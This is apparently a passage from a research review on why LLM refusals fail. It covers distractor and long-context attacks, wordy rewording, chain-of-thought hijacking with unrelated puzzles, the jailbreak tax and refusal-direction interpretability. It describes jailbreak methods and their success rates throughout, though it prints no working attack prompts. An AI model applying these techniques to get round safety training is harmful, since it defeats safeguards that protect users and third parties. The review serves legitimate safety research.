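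The type of output requested can matter more than any of the cues. Jordan took 265 prompts that models sometimes refused, all of which requested something usable such as instructions or code, and rewrote them to request an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten prompts on every try.

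## Harmful requests placed among unrelated material

Unlike persuasive cues, distractors give the model no reason to comply. The usual hypothesis about how they might weaken refusal comes from research on arithmetic.

### From arithmetic to refusal

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) reports that adding one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems made a model less accurate. For example, a problem about how many apples Lucy has left might also mention her brother's shoe size. When the model worked step by step, its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 72.4%. Telling it to ignore irrelevant details helped.

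Irrelevant material might make a model less likely to notice that a request is harmful, and so less likely to refuse it. But it could also make the model worse at carrying out the request. If "Call me a jerk" appeared in the middle of a long article about canals, the model might insult the user, which would be a successful jailbreak, but it might instead refuse, or summarise the article and ignore the request.

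Irrelevant material still affects newer models. *Lost in the Noise* tested seven reasoning models on eleven sets of questions and tool-use tasks. Adding an unrelated document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 70.8. Adding text that resembled the question but did not help answer it lowered the score to 48.0. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that distractors lowered reasoning models' scores on maths problems in Bangla by 14 to 20 percentage points, even though these models wrote about five times as much as standard ones.

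Neither result is about refusing harmful requests. *Lost in the Noise* concludes that random distractors are enough to bypass a model's guardrails, but its evidence for this is weak. It cites a test of social bias on which Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 94.0% to 60.5% when the added text resembled the questions. With a random document, the score was still 90.0%. The test also measures stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions, which are very different from help with a crime.

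### A request inside a larger task

In *Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2024) based an attack on the hypothesis. They had a language model write templates that made the harmful request a minor part of a complex, unrelated task, then improve the templates by trial and error. They excluded role-play so they could study distraction separately.

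On the trimmed set of 50 AdvBench requests, the best template succeeded 70.0% of the time on Llama 2, 66.7% on GPT-3.5 and 38.0% on GPT-4. Plain requests never succeeded on any of the three. Picking the best of 50 templates could have inflated these rates, but the attack also did well on the other 470 AdvBench requests, succeeding 59.4% of the time on Llama 2, 60.3% on GPT-3.5 and 46.8% on GPT-4. The rates are mainly of historical interest, because they describe models from 2023 and the researchers told Meta and OpenAI about the attack before publishing it.

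Xiao and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much the rest depends on it. One of the attack's two main components hid the request inside the unrelated task, and the other steered the model's answer back towards the request. The researchers removed each in turn and generated new templates.

| Version of the attack | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
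| Both components | 34% | 34% |
| Without the distraction | 2% | 34% |
| Without the steering | 36% | 8% |

The complete attack did worse here than in the main experiment because a different model wrote the templates, without any examples to work from.

The attack depended almost entirely on the distraction on Llama 2, but on GPT-3.5 it depended on the steering, and removing the distraction made no difference. The two models seem to have had different weaknesses, and a prompt with both components could exploit either one. If distraction were a general cause of compliance, removing it should have weakened the attack on both models. Someone who saw only the top row of the table might have concluded that distraction worked equally well on both.

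These percentages each come from a single search tested on 50 requests, so 34% is 17 requests and 2% is one. Repeated runs of other versions of the search varied by up to about 14 points either side of the average. The two large drops, of 32 and 26 points, are probably real, but the difference between 34% and 36% is too small to be meaningful.

The drop on GPT-3.5 without the steering may have come from answers that strayed from the request, rather than from more refusals. Xiao and colleagues noticed that when they only hid the request, models often wrote about the surrounding task and barely addressed the request. The judge counted an answer as a success only if it was both harmful and relevant, so both these answers and refusals could count as failures. The published figures do not separate the two.

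It is also unclear whether distraction made the attack work on Llama 2. As with Wei and colleagues' distractors, the model could not finish the unrelated task without answering the harmful request, so pressure to finish the task may explain the result. Testing the effect of distraction alone requires unrelated material that contains no task. Long documents can provide that, but their length introduces other complications.

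### What a long prompt can do to a model

A long prompt can change a model's answer in at least three ways. The model may give less attention to the request, fail to recognise its purpose, or become less competent in general. A lower refusal rate does not show which of these happened.

Attention is partly a matter of arithmetic. Each attention head gives every token in the prompt a score, s, and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

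share of token i = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)].

If every token had the same score, a five-token request would get 5% of an attention head's weight in a 100-token prompt and 0.01% in a 50,000-token prompt. In practice, heads score tokens very unequally, so the request can keep a large share, but every added token takes some of the weight.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured the request's share of attention while a program searched for gibberish suffixes. They divided it by the share the same request received without a suffix. On Gemma 2, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. The suffix was 60 tokens long throughout, so extra length cannot explain the fall. The ratio also fell on three other small models and for two other kinds of jailbreak.

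Hu and colleagues then made the models concentrate their attention on fewer tokens, and the attacks succeeded less often. The researchers point out that a model might concentrate on the attacker's added text, miss the request and write something harmless, so the result does not prove that restoring attention to the request restores refusal. They also did not test long, harmless padding, so their results make it plausible, but do not show, that such padding draws attention away from the request.

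A model can also process all the relevant text without identifying its purpose. This is most likely when no single passage contains the request. For instance, a prompt might convey "Call me a jerk" only through separate hints, none of which is a request for an insult.

It is easier to demonstrate that long prompts make models less competent in general. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the facts and the question in ordinary test problems. With 30,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Performance also fell when the filler was blank space, and even when the researchers prevented the models from attending to the filler. The effect was less consistent on commercial models. With 30,000 tokens of blank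 space, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on arithmetic problems, while Gemini gained 6.2.

A model that is worse at noticing requests in long texts can give both fewer refusals and fewer harmful answers. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that one model often seemed to miss a request in the middle of a long text, so it neither refused the request nor carried it out.

### Long documents and padding

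In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models risky instructions, both alone and with documents averaging 5,424 words. Every model had a lower safety rate with the documents. The rate fell from 74.2% to 13.4% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 89.9% to 77.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Part of this fall comes from stricter scoring. The researchers tried each instruction before and after the document, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe. If the document had no effect and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an unsafe answer 10.1% of the time in each position, up to 20.2% of cases would include at least one unsafe answer. The actual figure was 22.3%, so the scoring could explain nearly all of the change. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives at most 51.6%, far below the actual 86.6%.

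Each document also dealt with the same subject as its instruction, so it was not a distractor and might have supplied harmful details or made the instruction seem more legitimate. Lu and colleagues found that relevant documents made the safety problems worse, an effect that unrelated padding would not explain.

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested padding more directly. They gave harmful and harmless tasks to four models acting as agents, which worked in several steps and used tools such as a simulated web search. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task. The padding consisted of random tokens, fiction, articles related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks.

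Refusal rates rose for some models and fell for others. When random tokens followed the task, GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate for harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but the main text describes the rate as halving, which would leave it at about 40%. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested. DeepSeek V3.1 refused slightly less often at first, then much more often as the prompt approached the maximum length the model accepts.

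Grok 4 Fast did not become more useful to an attacker as its refusals fell. Its scores on both harmful and harmless tasks dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and its score on harmless tasks reached zero at 200,000. A general loss of competence explains this better than a specific failure of safety training. GPT-4.1 nano's performance on harmless tasks also fell, from 80% to 40%.

The type and position of the padding affected how well the models carried out harmful tasks. GPT-4.1 nano did best with fiction, worse with random tokens and worst with descriptions of other tasks, which competed most directly with the harmful task. GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4 Fast both lost performance faster when the padding came after the task.

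The study has important limits. It used only the easiest versions of its tasks, which came with detailed instructions, and GPT-4.1 nano judged its own refusals. The researchers accessed some models through an outside service that may have added filters. They suspect something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals at long lengths.

Research on harmless questions supports that suspicion. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, generated a reference work about 8,780 imaginary star systems, guilds and creatures, then asked models questions that contained false premises. One question gave the wrong width for a star and asked whether it was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 always answered when the text was about 2,000 tokens long, but declined 89.6% of the time at 128,000. The rate at which Sonnet 5 declined rose from 15.4% to 78.8% at 512,000 tokens. This rate rose on all five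 models tested, though not steadily. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, it reached 35.0% at 256,000 tokens and fell to 25.0% at 512,000.

The models could still retrieve the information. At 64,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered at least 98% of straightforward factual questions correctly, but it declined to answer 70.4% of the questions with false premises.

These results are evidence against a simple rule that longer prompts mean less refusal, but they do not measure safety training, because the width of an imaginary star is not dangerous information. They also suggest a problem for studies like that of Hadeliya and colleagues. A judge that looks for statements such as "I can't answer that" may count a response as a safety refusal when the model was only confused.

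### Harmful aims scattered through a text

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested whether 15 models would recognise a harmful aim that no single passage stated. For each of 100 AdvBench requests, one version of the prompt contained the request word for word, while the others contained fragments that implied it only when read together. Every version ended with the same neutral question. The prompts contained either no other text or enough text from books to reach 16,000 or 64,000 tokens.

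The table shows the average share of answers that did not fully carry out the harmful aim.

| How the prompt presented the aim | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Implied by fragments | 55% | 43% | 42% |

The top row comes closest to testing distraction directly, because the request stays intact and the books contain no instructions for the model. The average safe share fell by only five points, and more than half of that drop came from Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100% to 55%. Most of the models almost never carried out a clearly stated harmful request, even when the surrounding text was as long as a short novel.

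Splitting up the aim had a much larger effect, lowering the average from 100% to 55% before the researchers added any unrelated text. The added text lowered it by another 13 points. The effect of length also varied between models. When results were averaged over the different ways of splitting the aim, 12 of the 15 models were less safe at 64,000 tokens than with no added text. The share for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 91% to 40%, but Qwen3-Next's rose from 44% to 60%.

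Fu and colleagues counted any answer short of full compliance as safe, including vague answers and ones that missed the point. A model too confused to assemble the fragments would therefore look safer, which might explain some of the increases in the share of safe answers. A general loss of competence is a poor explanation for the decreases, since it should have raised that share.

The researchers also split up harmless aims in the same way. At 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-20b worked out the harmless aim 95% to 100% of the time, depending on how they split it. With harmful aims, only 40% to 53% of its answers were safe. The model could usually put the fragments together, but it often didn't refuse when the result was harmful.

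At 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b's share of safe responses rose with more reasoning, from 12% at the lowest setting to 40% at the middle one and 63% at the highest. *Lost in the Noise*, however, reports that longer reasoning was associated with more mistakes when distractors were present. The two findings are compatible because extra reasoning could help a model notice harm while also giving it more chances to use irrelevant facts.

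Fu and colleagues examined the written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b to see why its answers became safer. At 16,000 tokens and the lowest setting, the model assembled the fragments without recognising the harm in 72.7% of cases and complied with a warning in another 20.3%. At the highest setting, these shares fell to 13.0% and 10.0%. Most of the improvement came with better recognition of harm, although the researchers note that this does not establish the cause.

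Further safety training also helped, but it led to many more refusals of harmless prompts. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of a small reasoning model that their developers had given extra safety training, each with a different method. The share of safe responses to prompts with implied harmful aims rose from 34.2% to 82.3% with the first method and to 55.0% with the second. On a separate set of harmless prompts, the refusal rate rose from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4% respectively, so some of the gain probably came from a general tendency to refuse.

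## Long-winded rewording of harmful requests

A wordy prompt keeps the whole harmful request in one passage instead of scattering it in fragments, so only the wording can hide it. Yadav, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *InfoFlood* that the wording often succeeds. They propose that complicated language causes "information overload", in which the safeguard no longer detects that the request is harmful, but the model can still process it well enough to answer.

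### The information-overload attack

Yadav and colleagues had a language model rewrite each request as a long passage of dense, formal prose. "Call me a jerk" might become two hundred official-sounding words about applying a mildly disparaging term to the enquirer. When a passage failed, the program revised it and tried again.

The targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the smallest Llama 3.1 model. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. The requests came from the trimmed AdvBench set, a similar set of 100 called JailbreakBench, and a random sample of 200 from JailbreakHub, the collection that Shen and colleagues built.

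The table shows the success rates, with those for the best of five earlier attacks in brackets. The best earlier attack was always one that combines a template with a suffix found by search.

| Requests | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 100% (100%) | 96% (56%) | 100% (94%) | 86% (72%) |
| JailbreakBench | 96% (93%) | 86% (68%) | 96% (81%) | 75% (69.5%) |
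| JailbreakHub | 69.5% (72%) | 63% (51.5%) | 79% (75.5%) | 66% (59%) |

These are high rates for such a strict threshold, though all four models are now old. The lead over other attacks is less certain. Persuasive prompts succeeded on only 6% of the AdvBench requests with GPT-4o, whereas Souly and colleagues found that persuasion was one of the few methods that drew useful answers from that model. The two studies used different requests and scoring, but this one may also have tested weaker versions of the rival attacks than it could have.

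The attack also made several attempts at each request. Its success rate climbed over the first few revisions and levelled off at around ten revisions, but the results include no comparison with plain requests sent equally often. Repetition probably explains only a small part of the 96% success rate on GPT-4o. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 plain requests to Llama 2 a hundred times, only half succeeded even once according to their quality-rating judge.

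Prompts of about 190 to 270 words worked best. Very long prompts may obscure what the user wants. But the program could add text after a failed attempt, so the longest prompts may have done worse because they were written for the hardest requests.

### What the embeddings show

To test whether the rewording hid the intent, Yadav and colleagues compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. They took embeddings from the last layer of Llama 3.1 for 50 plain harmful requests, 50 reworded ones and 50 safe ones. They then measured the cosine distance between pairs of embeddings a and b:

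distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The average distance from safe requests was 0.20 for reworded requests and 0.59 for plain harmful ones. The researchers conclude that the rewording removes the signs of harmful intent from the model's internal representation.

The result fits their hypothesis, but an embedding also reflects a text's length, tone and format. The reworded requests were supposed to ask for the same things as the plain harmful ones, yet they were 0.56 away from them, almost as far as the safe requests were. The model answered many reworded requests, so it must still have represented what they asked for. The distance barely reflects this shared meaning, so it probably measures something else, such as style. If the safe requests were also long or formal, style alone could have put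 them close to the reworded ones.

The choice of layer adds another difficulty. A model picks its next token from the output of its last layer, so prompts it is about to answer may have similar embeddings there, which may differ from those of prompts it is about to refuse. This similarity could then be a result of the model's decision to comply, rather than its cause.

A more direct test is to look for a signal of harm and check whether it is still there after the request is reworded. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests in seven other grammatical forms, for example by turning a command into a question. They tested 16 models, with ten tries per prompt. The most effective form had a success rate 15 to 71 percentage points higher than the original commands.

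The researchers then built a simple detector from the models' activations on commands alone. It checked whether a new prompt looked more like the average harmful command or the average harmless one on a similar subject. The detector was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about equally well on every grammatical form. The models' internal signs of harm were therefore weak but hardly changed by the rewording, even though the models answered more of the harmful requests.

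Klerings and colleagues also found evidence that refusal depends partly on grammar. In a small Gemma 2 model, they amplified an internal feature associated with commands. The model then refused every harmful request it had previously answered in another form. Amplifying randomly chosen features produced a refusal only 18% of the time. With the command feature amplified, the model also refused about half of the similar but harmless requests it had answered before, so some of the effect was a general increase in refusals.

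This dependence seems to come from training. Between 59% and 87% of the English prompts in three public training collections ended in a command, depending on the collection and the training stage. Klerings and colleagues trained one small Llama model on safety examples written as commands, and another on examples in mixed forms. In the grammatical form where the first model was weakest, harmful requests succeeded 85% of the time against it and 8% of the time against the second. Harmful commands, however, succeeded more often against the second model (23%, compared with 0% for the first). Because the researchers controlled the safety examples, this is unusually direct evidence for mismatched generalisation, but it concerns grammar, and the rewritten requests did not need to be long.

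### Separating length from framing

The information-overload prompts were longer than the plain requests, but they also framed the request differently and cited invented research to support it. False support is a persuasive cue, and the Wharton experiments showed that such cues can raise compliance even when length barely changes. The study therefore cannot show whether length, complexity, framing or persuasion made the attack work.

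Other evidence suggests that style can matter without much extra length. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) took 2,134 harmful requests and removed phrases such as "create a list of", leaving only the harmful subject. Of 36 models, 32 complied more often with the original wording. The increase correlated only weakly with the removed phrase's length (0.129) and complexity (0.078), each of which accounted for less than 2% of the variation between requests. These phrases are usually only a few words long, so the result may not apply to a prompt of two hundred words.

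The same researchers combined six styles with 50 harmful subjects. Asking for a list raised the success rate by an average of 1.5 percentage points, a legal style by 5.1 and a Shakespearean style by 28.7. A study that compared only plain and Shakespearean requests might have wrongly attributed the 28.7-point increase to complexity.

To isolate wordiness, an experimenter could write four versions of each request. "Call me a jerk" could appear on its own, in a long neutral paragraph, in a short prompt with an invented study recommending the insult, and in a long prompt with the same invented study. If p is the success rate, then

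effect of length = p(long, neutral) − p(short, neutral).

The experimenter could also check whether false support works better inside a long prompt by calculating

[p(long, supported) − p(long, neutral)] − [p(short, supported) − p(short, neutral)].

Adding a version that is just as long but written in simple sentences would separate the effect of length from that of complexity. The experimenter would have to finalise all the versions before testing any of them on the target model, because revising only the failures would favour the revised versions. Each version would need the same number of tries and several different wordings, and people would have to confirm that they all asked for the same thing. The experimenter could also ask the model to summarise each request in a few words. If the hypothesis is right, the model should be able to do so even for requests it fails to refuse.

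### Whether the answers are useful

A wordy prompt can avoid a refusal and still fail to get what the attacker wanted. Yadav and colleagues sorted failed attempts into three categories: refusals, answers that became too abstract, and answers that lost the original aim. For instance, a model asked for a news article might explain how to write one instead. It might also respond to a long-winded request to call the user a jerk by gently saying only that the user can be difficult.

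The researchers do not say how often each kind of failure occurred, so we don't know how often wordiness makes the attack fail, though it could be often. When Nguyen and colleagues tested a different attack that repeatedly rephrases requests, the small model Qwen3-8B gave at least one answer without a refusal phrase to every request, but only 4% of the requests succeeded under the quality-rating judge. On Vicuna, another small model, the figures were 98% and 64%.

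Requiring a score of 10 out of 10 should have excluded many poor answers from the information-overload results. Still, Souly and colleagues found that scores produced with the same judging instructions were about 0.15 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the resulting ranking of jailbreak methods had a correlation of only 0.25 with people's ranking. One answer that Yadav and colleagues print cites the prompt's invented research as if it were real, which would be a serious flaw if the attacker needed accurate information.

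Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT to measure usefulness as well as willingness. It has 313 harmful requests with answers that a person could check, and a language model scores each answer as

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that doesn't refuse but is neither specific nor convincing therefore scores 0. On 1,361 answers that people had also rated, the average score was 0.01 above the human ratings, compared with 0.48 above when answers were scored by searching for refusal phrases.

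The same study tried to separate a model's willingness to answer from its ability to answer well. The researchers applied their 37 jailbreaks to requests for Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, so refusals could hardly affect the result. They also applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals on other models tended to produce worse answers.

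Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with questions that have known answers. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers. Their measure was

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy,

where jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model did not refuse. A tax of 0 means that the jailbreak cost nothing, and a tax of 100% means that every answer was wrong.

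The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks. Showing the model many examples of forbidden questions with answers reduced accuracy only slightly. PAIR, which rewrites the request, cut a Llama 3.1 model's accuracy on school maths problems by 91%, from 94% correct to about 8%. Part of that loss could come from rewrites that dropped or changed details of the problem. But TAP, a related attack whose rewriting model had instructions to keep the core information, still reduced accuracy by more than 40% on the hardest competition problems. Larger Llama models did not consistently lose less accuracy.

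Nikolić and colleagues also tested ordinary safety training. They rewrote maths problems to involve subjects such as bombs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to answer them. The PAIR and TAP jailbreaks got it to answer more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy from any jailbreak was 26%. The near-total loss of accuracy on Llama is therefore a poor guide to other models and tasks.

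The 2026 follow-up by Zhu and colleagues found much smaller losses on strong Claude models. But its 28 jailbreaks encoded the question or put it in a fixed template, and none had a language model reword it. The researchers also counted the best result from ten ways of asking for the answer. An attack that rewrites the question can lose information that even a capable model cannot recover, so these results don't show that a wordy rewording would cause equally small losses.

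Jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to reduce the models' accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across all the jailbreaks and 0.72 among the nine that used no cipher. Once the researchers accounted for length, the predictability of the text gave no clear further information about the loss. Longer jailbreaks also tended to be more complicated in other ways, so length itself may not have caused the loss. The losses were larger on questions that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a task with several steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% on average.

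Jailbreaks may reduce the quality of a model's output less on writing tasks than on calculations. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *JailNewsBench*, asked models to turn real news stories into false ones, with and without five kinds of jailbreak. The jailbreaks raised success rates by 24 to 29 percentage points on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average harmfulness of the articles fell from 2.9 to 2.6 on GPT-5, rose from 3.1 to 3.3 on Gemini and stayed at 2.7 on Claude. The comparison is imperfect because it leaves out refusals, so the two sets of articles may cover different stories. None of the five jailbreaks was a wordy rewording, but a wordy rewording would probably also reduce quality less for propaganda than for a calculation.

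## Long unrelated reasoning before a harmful request

Besides making the prompt wordy, an attacker can try to make a reasoning model write more before it answers. Developers expected this reasoning to make refusals more reliable, and in several experiments it did. However, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that models often complied with harmful requests after reasoning at length about something else.

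### Why developers expected reasoning to help

A standard chatbot starts its answer as soon as it has processed the prompt. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes some safety failures to this lack of time to reason, and others to models having to infer safety rules from examples of good and bad answers. OpenAI therefore began teaching its reasoning models the text of the rules. It first trains a model to be helpful, without safety data. It then gives the model prompts together with the relevant rules, collects reasoning that refers to those rules, and deletes the rules from the prompts. Training on these examples teaches the model to recall the rules unaided. Finally, a scoring model that can see the rules rewards good answers.

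This should help most against obfuscation. If a user puts "Call me a jerk" into a simple cipher, a reasoning model can decode the request and check the plain version against the rules before it answers. OpenAI published an example in which its o1 model did this with a harmful request and refused.

In its safety report on o1, OpenAI (2024) says the model responded safely to 92% of a set of difficult harmful requests, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. o1 also answered 94% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 92.4% for GPT-4o, so it was not simply refusing more requests of every kind. But the two models were trained differently, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from reasoning before each answer.

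### Varying the amount of reasoning

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues varied how much reasoning OpenAI's models did, without extra training against attacks. Forty people tried to jailbreak o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. At each level they kept going until they had 20 successful prompts. The researchers then tried those prompts at the other four levels.

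| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts written for other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

If every attempt had the same chance of working, an average over 20 successes would typically be off by about 22%. So the differences between the middle levels could easily be noise, but the doubling from the lowest level to the highest is probably real. Resistance to 35 existing jailbreaks also rose almost steadily with more reasoning.

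More reasoning did not help the model resist a program that could freely rewrite harmful requests. The program succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules. They say the program usually removed the harmful intent from a request, and the model then gave general information that its rules may have allowed. The judge compared this answer with the original request and counted the attack as a success. Their explanation is a reasonable defence of the model, but an answer the rules allowed could still be useful to an attacker.

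Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran a similar test on 12 downloadable models. They cut short or prolonged the models' reasoning, with limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Longer reasoning helped a lot against prompt injection. QwQ-32B ignored the planted instructions about 35% of the time at the shortest limit and 75% at the longest. The researchers had explicitly told the models to ignore such instructions, so the models had a clear rule to apply in their extra reasoning.

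Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of plain harmful requests at every reasoning limit, even though the longest limit was 160 times the shortest. This is evidence against the idea that long reasoning alone makes a model less likely to refuse.

### Compliance after long reasoning

Zhao and colleagues first ran a pilot on s1-32B, a downloadable reasoning model, using 100 HarmBench requests. The model complied with 27% of the requests when they replaced its reasoning with a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned normally, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer than usual.

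The pilot used no unrelated material, so the model was presumably reasoning about the harmful request itself. The longest condition also added an instruction to reason at length. Following that instruction may have made the model more likely to help, as with the instructions that Wei and colleagues tested in 2023.

In the main experiment, the attack placed unrelated puzzles before the harmful request, so that the model first reasoned at length about something harmless. The table compares the attack's success rates on 100 HarmBench requests with the best of three earlier attacks on reasoning models.

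| Model | Unrelated puzzles | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 65% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 100% | 66% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 94% | 22% |

The attack also succeeded on every request to four other models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was both one of the targets and the judge of the answers. A bias towards its own answers could have affected its 99% success rate, but not the results for the other three models. A bigger problem is that the attack could revise a prompt after a failure, and the comparison doesn't include plain requests sent equally often or puzzles that needed little reasoning. The rates therefore show that the whole attack was very effective, but not that the length of the reasoning was the cause.

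### The refusal direction

Zhao and colleagues used the refusal direction to find out what long reasoning does inside a model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the discovery of this direction to Andy Arditi and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that removing this one direction from a model's activations makes the model refuse less.

Zhao and colleagues calculated the refusal direction in Qwen3-14B, a downloadable model with 40 layers. They compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, much as Chua and colleagues did. They tried different layers and token positions and kept the direction whose removal reduced refusal most, which came from layer 25.

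The refusal component measures how far an activation points in that direction:

R = ⟨h_last, v_refusal⟩.

Here v_refusal is the direction, scaled to length one, and h_last is the activation at the last token the model has processed. Both are lists of numbers, and the brackets mean multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. If v_refusal were (0.6, 0.8) and h_last were (5, 10), R would be 3 + 8 = 11. Removing the direction means subtracting R × v_refusal from the activation, which in this example leaves (−1.6, 1.2) and reduces R to 0.

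Removing the direction raised Qwen3-14B's compliance with harmful instructions from 11% to 91%, and adding it lowered compliance with harmless instructions from 94% to 1%. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction affects refusal in this model rather than just correlating with it.

Other reasoning models are harder to control this way. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four downloadable ones and found that removing refusal directions increased harmful compliance less reliably than in models without reasoning. Removing them also damaged the models' general abilities, so some changes in behaviour may have little to do with safety. A model may also have more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes several that differ but have much the same effect when strengthened.

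A reasoning model's refusal also depends on what it has already written. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of a small DeepSeek-R1 model to make it comply. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original reasoning, 70% when they deleted it, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under the altered activations. With the new reasoning in place, 48% of the effect remained after the researchers stopped altering the activations. The written text can therefore carry a decision to refuse or comply into later parts of the answer.

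### How refusal dilution is supposed to work

Zhao and colleagues call their explanation refusal dilution. As a model writes, each new activation depends on the earlier tokens the model attends to. Tokens from a harmful request push the activation towards refusal, and tokens from harmless puzzle reasoning push it away. Longer puzzle reasoning leaves the request a smaller share of attention, until the refusal component is too weak to produce a refusal.

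A simplified version of the idea is

R ≈ aH + (1 − a)B,

where a is the share of attention on the harmful request, H is the request's contribution to R, and B is the contribution of everything else. Suppose H is 10, B is −1, and the model refuses whenever R is above 0. It would then stop refusing once the request's share fell below about 9%. A real model combines information in much more complicated ways, but this shows how harmless text could tip the balance without hiding the request.

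The researchers first tested whether R falls as reasoning grows. They put the same puzzle before harmless instructions, harmful ones, and harmful ones inside a DAN-style template. They cut text from the middle of the model's puzzle reasoning to get six lengths from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. In the later layers, R fell with length for both kinds of harmful instruction and changed little for harmless ones. gpt-oss-20b showed the same pattern less strongly between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

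This experiment is better controlled than the pilot because the prompt stayed the same and only the amount of reasoning changed. But the researchers measured R at the end of the puzzle reasoning, before the model had started on the request. A model working on a puzzle may well show little sign of refusing, and the signal could return when it gets to the request.

Next, they measured attention in Qwen3-14B with the ratio

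attention to the harmful request / attention to the puzzle in the prompt.

The average fell about 17%, from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000. That is a modest change over a much narrower range than the one used for R.

The ratio also measures something slightly different from dilution. If the new reasoning drew attention equally from every part of the prompt, the request and the puzzle would lose the same proportion of their attention, and the ratio would not change. The fall shows that the model was attending to the puzzle more than to the request, which is expected while it is solving the puzzle.

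In the last test, Zhao and colleagues picked out 60 attention heads, in layers 15 to 35, whose attention ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning got longer. Switching off six of them reduced R more than switching off six random heads, and heads in earlier layers had a larger effect. These heads therefore help produce the refusal signal. To show that long reasoning causes compliance by weakening them, the researchers would need to restore the heads' attention to the request during a long puzzle and see whether the model refused again.

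### Whether dilution explains the jailbreaks

The internal measurements come from Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b, but the success rates of 94% to 100% come from other models, most of which outsiders cannot inspect. The refusal signal might weaken in the same way inside Claude or Gemini, though the evidence for this is indirect.

GPT-5 mini allows a partial test of whether the puzzle attack depends on long reasoning, because users can set the model's reasoning effort. On 50 HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded 72% of the time at minimal effort, 76% at low and 68% at high. The largest gap is only four requests, so the results show no clear trend. If long reasoning were essential, the attack should have succeeded much less often at minimal effort. Zhao and colleagues point out that the effort setting may not correspond closely to the length of the reasoning, and a model that reasons little before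 answering can still work through a puzzle in its answer.

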